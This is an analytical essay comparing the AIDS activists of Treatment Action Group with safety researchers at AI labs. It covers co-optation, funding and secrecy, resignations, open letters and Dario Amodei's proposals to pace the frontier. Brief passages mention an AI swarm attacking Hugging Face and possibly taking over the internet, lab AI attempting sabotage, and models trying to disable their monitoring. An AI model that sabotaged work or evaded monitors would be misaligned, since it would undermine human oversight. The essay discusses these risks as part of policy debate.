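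Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted this was a mistake. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have insisted on being able to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was holding some back to check the results independently.

This supports the protesters' accusation, because an outside group accepted a lab's money along with a duty to keep quiet. The silence misled the contributors, some of whom might not have wanted to help a lab measure its progress. But the funding didn't control what Epoch said afterwards. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10 percent, less than half the figure its funder, OpenAI, had advertised. The two results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had used a different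 version of the model and probably more computing power. Even so, a captive evaluator would not have published the lower score.

### Resignations

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI also made departing staff promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement barred them from mentioning that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting and governance, had left that spring because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle very powerful AI responsibly. He refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After Piper's story appeared, OpenAI dropped the condition, released former employees from their promises and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. But the threat could have silenced people without being carried out, and nobody can know how many.

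In June 2024 people inside the industry made much the same accusation as the protesters. Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which said that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight and that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. The signers asked the labs to stop enforcing agreements against criticism and to let staff report dangers anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts. Some of them still worked at the labs and did not give their names.

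Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned the same month Piper's report appeared. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He then continued the same research at Anthropic instead of joining the protesters, which suggests that he objected to how OpenAI was run, not to safety work inside labs.

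People have left Anthropic too. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team, left in February 2026 with a public letter saying that the world was in peril from AI and other crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Coxon resigned that September. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), quoting The New York Times, noted that the resignation came days before the company's chief executive called for a slowdown.

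These cases show that access does not silence everyone. They are weaker evidence about the people who stay, because resignations reveal only the views of people willing to leave. Hubinger spoke as bluntly as Coxon while keeping his job, so at least one lab tolerated that much candor in 2026. But an employee can more easily tell the public that all the labs are dangerous than say that their own employer is breaking a particular promise.

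### "Someone careful should be there"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the fullest defense of working inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the danger of AI depends on how people build it. Since several companies and countries can build it, he argued, careful people can do more by joining in than by staying out. In his view, a careful lab publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and it attracts good researchers, so competitors have to become more careful to hire such people. He calls this a "race to the top."

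Amodei described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. Once a few recruits had cited a practice, he wrote, the other companies almost always became more interested in it. He didn't name any practice that had spread this way, so his claim is hard to check. His account also partly confirms Ellen's complaint, because it means Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts talent that makes the company more competitive. Amodei conceded that there was a real tension, since a leading lab has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

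Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made a more modest case in *Ten People on the Inside* (2025). He imagined a lab that was racing ahead and mostly ignoring the danger, but that employed about ten people who took it seriously. With a little computing power and some freedom to act, those ten could set up basic protections, such as monitoring the lab's own AI for attempts at sabotage. The protections could prevent some disasters, though they would not make the lab safe.

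His argument doesn't require the lab's leaders to be trustworthy, so evidence of bad leadership doesn't refute it. But it assumes that the lab will race whether or not the ten people are there, which the protesters doubt. If safety-minded people all refused to work at the labs, the companies might find it harder to recruit, reassure regulators or win customers. Losing ten people would have little effect, but the labs employ far more than that.

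Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, moved from a large safety funder to Anthropic in late 2025. He thought there was a double-digit chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, but he expected to do more good by helping to shape how the company's models behaved. Protesters find this reasoning especially hard to accept because in most other industries nobody would be allowed to take such a risk with other people's lives, however good the staff's intentions.

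Insiders also say that protest can make the cause lose influence. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained that some of the least sensible people had dominated the debate on AI risk in 2023 and 2024. He wrote that they sounded religious and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. He thought this made a backlash inevitable and made AI risk a partisan issue on which governments could do little.

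In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that it linked to someone previously involved with StopAI. StopAI said it was committed to nonviolence, but one frightening report can damage the movement's reputation and undo a good deal of patient lobbying, including lobbying by people who have never broken the law.

Still, Amodei picked an easy target by concentrating on the least sensible voices. In his description, he doesn't answer the many people who think the risk is very high and argue their case calmly and with evidence. Three years of protest also didn't stop him from calling for a slowdown himself, or stop more than a thousand lab employees from asking the government for the means to achieve one.

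Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, argued in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023) that AI safety had a strong "inside game" but had neglected the public pressure that could complement it, and that the movement needed both. She granted that some of the field's worries about campaigning were reasonable. Her position is a better basis for cooperation than either camp's usual description of the other.

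### The letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned that AI might soon take over much of AI research, and that the resulting systems could improve faster than people could understand or control them. The signers asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

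The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and its website later listed 1,171. More people signed it than attended PauseAI's November rally, though signing a letter takes much less effort. Besides safety staff, the signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and several Anthropic founders.

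The open letter from frontier lab employees is hard to read as a revolt against their bosses. Mowshowitz recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic itself endorsed it. The signers wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it, and they demanded nothing of the companies they worked for.

Some signers went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

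A protester could fairly ask why a thousand people with such fears kept building the technology. Their letter cites the intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. That pressure is certainly strong. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of the stock market was tied to AI. But a thousand employees also have some power. They could have promised to stop work if their companies crossed a stated line, and the letter contained no such promise.

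### Amodei's proposals

Amodei had wanted the option of slowing down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) he said that the labs must do it. One reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, because AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but stronger, could take over the entire internet.

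He still thought the calls for a pause in 2023, the year PauseAI began, had made little sense. The models of that time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, he wrote, so researchers would have had little to study during the pause. He compared studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. His point about research is fair, but an international agreement takes years to negotiate. If governments had started negotiating in 2023, they might have had one ready when Amodei decided it was time to slow down.

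His November essay set out five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the access of an employee.
- A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one.
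- The law would pace the frontier itself, for example by blocking the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of ability before their safety and security had caught up.

Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block the release, training or internal use of any model that posed an unacceptable risk, but he again rejected a pause. He thought a pause could not be achieved, that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, and that the technology's benefits were too great to give up. Anthropic would meanwhile try a 14-day waiting period. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company was also delaying a major training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost the company much, and a protester would agree.

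Eli Lifland is a member of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave these median estimates of how much time the steps would gain and stressed that they were very uncertain.

| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
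| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively |
| Six-week delay of one training run | 2 to 3 days until AI has dangerous abilities |

The training delay gains so little because researchers can keep working on other improvements in the meantime. Lifland welcomed the waiting periods as practice and supported the requirements for risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators. But he thought the slowdown had to last many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so no purely domestic law could be enough. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the negotiations failed, he thought it should resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

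The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day waits. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September essay to slowing down to 50. After reading about the waits, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He wanted the car to stop. On his optimistic assumption that AI would need six more generations to reach the most dangerous level, the waits would add up to 84 days, even if each one stopped progress completely.

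Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei didn't really argue for his claim that everything would turn out well if people did their jobs. The plan depends on Amodei's confidence in this. If making AI safe takes one or two extra years, the proposed law might provide a useful part of that time, but if it takes ten, the law would barely help.

PauseAI had already rallied for a moratorium nine days before the essay appeared, and Irreplaceable had called for a freeze at its walkout. StopAI wants a permanent ban, so no waiting period could satisfy it. Yet Amodei's plan would give the government the legal power to halt a training run. Protesters who dismiss the plan as public relations may be overlooking how useful that power could be to them, since a later government could apply it much more strictly than Amodei intends.

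### "Regulatory capture" from the other side

Amodei's critics also include people who think he wants too much regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, called the November plan "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in early December. He meant, in George Stigler's sense of the term, that Anthropic was seeking rules that would protect it from competitors.

Sacks had made a similar argument in October about a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would count a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. He warned that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He had a point, because computing power gets cheaper every year. Smaller companies would in time cross a fixed threshold meant for the largest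 ones, and they would find it harder to afford the auditors and paperwork. Congress could fix this by raising the threshold over time or by applying the rules only to companies above a certain size.

The broader accusation is weaker. A company seeking protection from competition would not normally ask for the government to have the power to block its products, or delay its own training run before any law required it. But those sacrifices might be small for Anthropic compared with the advantage of helping to write the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argued from the left that regulation was necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

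Sacks and the protesters agree that the labs could slow down without waiting for Washington. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported that Sacks had asked in September why the labs needed permission. PauseAI has long said that each lab should stop regardless of what the others do. Sacks's question embarrasses the labs because Anthropic's voluntary steps show that some delay is possible. Amodei replies that a lab that stopped alone would lose its influence over the others, which might then carry on less carefully.

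According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks wanted product liability rather than government approval to discipline the companies. Under product liability, people harmed by an AI product could sue the company that made it. This could work well for a faulty medical chatbot or a data breach. It offers much less protection against the disaster Coxon and Hubinger described, because nobody would be left to sue.

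## How far does the comparison between TAG and AI safety insiders hold?

TAG's closest counterparts in AI safety are outside evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI, which deal with the labs without working for them. Safety staff inside the labs resemble TAG less because they depend far more on the institution they hope to change, and outsiders have fewer ways to find out whether working there has changed them.

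### Comparisons already in print

Writers on AI protest have looked for lessons in several older movements, but none seems to have compared TAG, or ACT UP's split, with safety staff at the labs. The comparison below is therefore new, and nobody has yet had the chance to criticize it.

*Go Mobilize?*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by the user charlieh943, examines the European protests of the late 1990s against genetically modified crops, whose organizers also wanted to stop a technology. charlieh943 later suggested that the Manhattan Project scientists who founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists might be a closer match for judging how well protesters understand the danger. Greenpeace and farmers led the campaign against the crops, whereas many AI researchers are themselves protesters.

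In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, cited the climate group Insulate Britain. Its roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, preferred the example of the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing public support. That combination is close to what ACT UP did before 1992. But the British campaign took twenty years to get its first act passed, and many people in AI safety don't think they have that long.

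AIDS activism has come up in the AI debate mainly as an argument against regulation. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which opposes AI licensing, recalls the 1988 protest outside the FDA and says the agency had denied dying patients a chance for too long. The paper responds to Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, who had said that the administration might release advanced models only after they had been "proven safe." It argues that delaying an AI model could do even more harm than delaying a drug because it could hold back the whole economy.

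This leaves out part of the history. ACT UP said in 1988 that it was "not asking the FDA to release drugs without safety or efficacy," according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). Gregg Gonsalves of TAG has objected to similar uses of ACT UP's legacy in medicine. In The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* (2023), he wrote that the early slogan "the FDA is killing us" was ready-made for politicians who wanted to deregulate drugs. He called what followed one of the great regrets of his life.

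### The four tests

The definitions of co-optation and capture led to four questions about TAG, and the same questions apply to AI.

| | TAG | Lab safety staff | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did demands weaken after access? | Not on research, perhaps on prices | Hard to tell | Little evidence |
| Did they act against their hosts? | Often | Sometimes, mostly through warnings and resignations | Sometimes |
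| Did they need their hosts' money? | Partly, and more by 1998 | Yes | It varies, but they all need access |
| Could the people they spoke for correct them? | Only from outside | Only from outside | Only from outside |

TAG's founders published their demands before they got their seats, so anyone can compare the research agenda of 1989 with what they asked for in 1994. Few lab employees have left a record like that, and many joined without having publicly demanded anything. If taking a job at a lab softens people's views, some of the softening may happen while they are deciding whether to accept it. Dario Amodei's demands have grown, and by November 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. But he runs his lab, so his case is weak evidence of how working there affects his employees.

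The record of insiders publicly opposing their host institutions is clearer. In July 1992, the week TAG presented its critique of the NIH, Mark Harrington debated Anthony Fauci on national television, according to a TAG chronology. Harrington sat on committees funded by Fauci's institute at the time. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans, yearly outside audits and whistleblower protections. OpenAI opposed the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI labs signed an open letter supporting it. The governor vetoed it.

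*AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that the companies had never been negotiating with moderate safety advocates: "We were being played." This is too sweeping, because Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But the bill was still vetoed, which shows how little the insiders' support achieved on its own. TAG got its NIH reform through Congress over Fauci's objections, while AI lab staff have won no comparable victory over their employers.

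Lab staff are clearly less financially independent than TAG, which funded its NIH campaign with grants from an AIDS charity project and a private fund. Outside researchers have more choice, because they can seek funding from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has directed $336 million to AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). But OpenAI has also offered grants for safety research since 2023, so researchers outside a lab may still be funded by one.

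Nobody in AI safety gives the people they claim to protect a good way to correct them. TAG's critics could at least go to the FDA's hearing in September 1994 and tell officials that New York activists did not speak for them. Lab staff who say they are protecting humanity answer to managers whom the public did not choose. The policy writer Anton Leicht, who has argued against trying to build a popular AI safety movement, received a complaint much like those made about TAG. Who gets to discuss the greatest risk to people's families, a reader wrote, "is not a decision for some small group in SF to make." Leicht replied that democratic engagement was clearly important and that he objected only to building it up strategically.

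The protesters weren't elected either. They can cite polls showing that voters dislike AI, but someone who dislikes AI because it threatens their job has not authorized PauseAI to speak for them about extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports an NBC News poll in which voters' net view of AI was worse than their view of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The voters' worries included jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance.

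### Working for the institution

Co-optation is more likely in AI than it was for TAG because AI companies have more power over the safety researchers they employ. Harrington sat on NIAID's committees but was not its employee. A safety researcher fired by a lab immediately loses their income, computing power and access to the company's unreleased models. Around 2022, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI also began tightening the rules on what staff could publish and post online, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

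It can happen without any threats. In a discussion of conflicts of interest on the forum thread *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, one commenter recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after starting work at Google, then slowly growing cynical again after leaving. This is only one person's memory, but it closely matches what James Kwak meant by cultural capture.

Employees can stop building the product, a power that TAG lacked. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) attributes much of AI researchers' early influence to the scarcity of their skills. Employees have used this power on a large scale at least once, though their aim was to get their chief executive reinstated. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five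 days.

Staying off the payroll doesn't remove the pressure entirely. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, an advocacy group that OpenAI subpoenaed. Her May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi covers a dispute where she had to decide how hard to push back against a company she would be negotiating with for years. Peter Staley faced the same decision before the 1990 march on the NIH. He went ahead, but he could risk offending Fauci partly because he had a thousand people with him.

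Doing some safety work well also requires access to the newest models. The interviewer in *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* found Holly Elmore's criticism of the labs clarifying, but noted that the labs' conflicted researchers produce some of the most important technical studies. If those researchers all left to protect their independence, the public would know much less about the models.

### Who was there first

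ACT UP's protests got its experts access to officials and drug companies. In June 1989, its members took over the stage at the international AIDS conference in Montréal and released their plan for parallel track. Fauci told The New York Times that it was a good idea, and the story made the front page. According to Treatment Action Group, Bristol-Myers then called the Treatment and Data Committee to say it wanted to provide ddI through expanded access.

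In AI, experts organized before protesters did. Researchers held a conference on safe AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and several thousand signed a set of principles drawn up at Asilomar, California, two years later. The first public protests against catastrophic AI risk came only in 2023. Protesters had not forced the labs to hire safety staff, so the labs had no protests to fear if they ignored that staff. This makes co-optation more likely, although Philip Selznick's definition fits badly here, because many safety researchers never threatened the labs and some founded one.

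In AI safety, experts and donors are now trying to create the kind of public movement that produced ACT UP's experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for experienced online creators, who had to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society. Some of these creators may come to care deeply about the subject. But a movement that depends on such programs would find it hard to turn against its funders, whereas ACT UP's rank-and-file members did turn against their experts.

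The order may matter less than whether insiders and protesters are both active at once. PauseAI's rally in November 2026 drew about 1,000 people, roughly as many as ACT UP brought to the NIH in 1990. But ACT UP's negotiators had helped plan their march and could tell Fauci the next morning what would satisfy them. Lab staff who want a slowdown have no such arrangement with PauseAI, and many would probably lose their jobs if they made one.

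### Having the disease

Many of TAG's founders already had HIV when they left ACT UP, according to Treatment Action Group's *TAG at 30*, so their bad advice could kill them. AI lab staff would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, but the rest of the world faces that danger too, without receiving the staff's salaries and shares. The risk to their own lives is therefore weaker protection against co-optation than it was for TAG's founders.

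AI safety insiders have less standing than the AIDS activists had. *HIV/AIDS Treatment Regulation* (Stubblefield, 2026), a case study of ACT UP's campaign to change the FDA, argues that the activists' experience was itself a form of expertise. It ends by suggesting that communities could use their own experience in a similar way to help govern new nuclear reactors. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so safety staff have to rely on technical knowledge, much of which they can get only with their employers' permission.

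Still, TAG's members may have been unusual, because having a disease doesn't reliably make people independent of the companies that sell drugs for it. Gonsalves, who has HIV, complained in The Nation that powerful patient groups were repeating drug companies' talking points, sometimes out of desperation and sometimes through collusion. He called the Alzheimer's Association's promotion of the drug aducanumab "a sorry tale." A healthy researcher may find it easier to doubt a company than a dying patient would, because the patient badly wants to believe that the company's drug works.

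### Faster or slower

AIDS activists and drug companies both wanted new drugs on sale soon. In the mid-1980s, according to Michigan Public (2019), only one private company was seriously pursuing a treatment, so patients wanted more companies to try. Even TAG's protests usually demanded faster progress. Treatment Action Group's *Annals of Crisis* describes, for instance, its direct action against the company Dai-Ichi over the "glacial" development of a drug for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer common in people with AIDS.

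AI protesters want the companies to slow down or stop. Bristol-Myers could give ddI away before approval and still expect to sell it later, but a lab could not give StopAI what it wants without closing its main business. Hiring more safety researchers and giving them computing power is much cheaper, so labs have a strong reason to offer their critics jobs. Anyone who accepts agrees, at least for now, to help a company that will keep building. This makes co-optation more likely for the staff but less likely for protesters who want a ban, because the labs have little to offer them.

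The best answer to this argument is that in 1994 TAG asked the FDA to hold back saquinavir when Roche, the agency's leaders and most other activists favored speed. "We don't just need drugs, we need information," Derek Link told Thomas. TAG kept its access to the FDA throughout, so insiders can ask for delay without losing access. But Link did not work for Roche, and TAG wanted Roche to sell the drug eventually.

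### Trials and catastrophes

The quarrel over saquinavir began in June 1994. By February 1996 Abbott had shown that a drug of the same class kept people alive, and activists on both sides could check their predictions against the deaths in its trial. Nobody can run a similar trial of advanced AI, because it would require comparing worlds that build it with worlds that don't.

The most important difference from TAG may be that a safety researcher who has drifted toward an employer's view of the risk may never see a result that proves that view wrong, and neither may colleagues who suspect the drift. That makes co-optation more likely and harder to detect. The protesters have the same problem, because only decades without a disaster could show that they had exaggerated the risk.

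But some of the evidence is missing because nobody has required it. In the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak cite the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Before the early 1960s, American companies did not have to prove that a drug was effective. Gonsalves writes that when the FDA later reviewed the drugs approved under the old rules, it judged a third of them ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing them in good faith.

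Tests can settle smaller disputes about AI quickly. Epoch took about four months to show that the public version of OpenAI's o3 scored far below the company's announced result on FrontierMath. Testers can also measure whether a model helps an attacker or tries to disable its monitoring. Such tests would expose an insider who made false claims about a particular model, but they could not settle whether a much more capable model will stay under control, which is what the staff and the protesters mostly disagree about.

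### A moratorium on contact

In 1991 some members of ACT UP proposed that the group stop meeting government officials for six months. Holly Elmore wants something similar in AI, but permanent. In *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, she told the podcast host Liron Shapira that she had called Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" for joining Anthropic. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she said. The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* includes, as a section heading, the advice that people who care about AI safety should not work for companies like Anthropic.

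Refusing contact puts pressure on an institution only if it needs the contact and can't get it elsewhere. NIAID needed activists in 1991, because patients who distrusted a trial could stay away from it. But it did not need ACT UP in particular. Martin Delaney of Project Inform and activists from other cities could have kept attending, and one activist could easily replace another. In February 1992, for example, Harrington took Delaney's place on the ACTG's committee on primary infection. A general ban on contact would probably have deprived ACT UP of its influence for six months and done Fauci very little harm.

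The narrower version that Sarah Schulman describes covered only unapproved meetings about women and had a better chance. By then officials wanted to be seen consulting women with HIV, and the rule would have made them go through the ACT UP members who had worked on the subject for years.

A mass resignation of safety staff would hurt a lab more than ACT UP's ban would have hurt NIAID, because safety staff are hard to replace. But it would also leave the most dangerous models with the people who worried about them least, and Buck Shlegeris's ten people could no longer install even basic protections. Amodei feared in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, so a six-month absence might cover the period when monitoring mattered most. The threat to leave will also lose its force if AI takes over the labs' research, which the signers of the July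 letter expected might happen soon.

A narrow refusal looks more promising in AI as well. Outside evaluators could agree to turn down any contract that stops them from publishing their results or saying who paid. This rule would have required Epoch to reject OpenAI's terms for FrontierMath, and the mathematicians would have known whom they were working for. A lab could still hire an evaluator that hadn't joined the agreement, so it would work only if most of the good evaluators joined. It would be much more effective if the law required outside testing, as Amodei proposes.

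Lab employees could promise to stop work on a model if their company broke a specific safety commitment. The signers of the July letter made no such promise. Employees who made one could keep monitoring the models in the meantime, and their managers would know exactly how to avoid a walkout.
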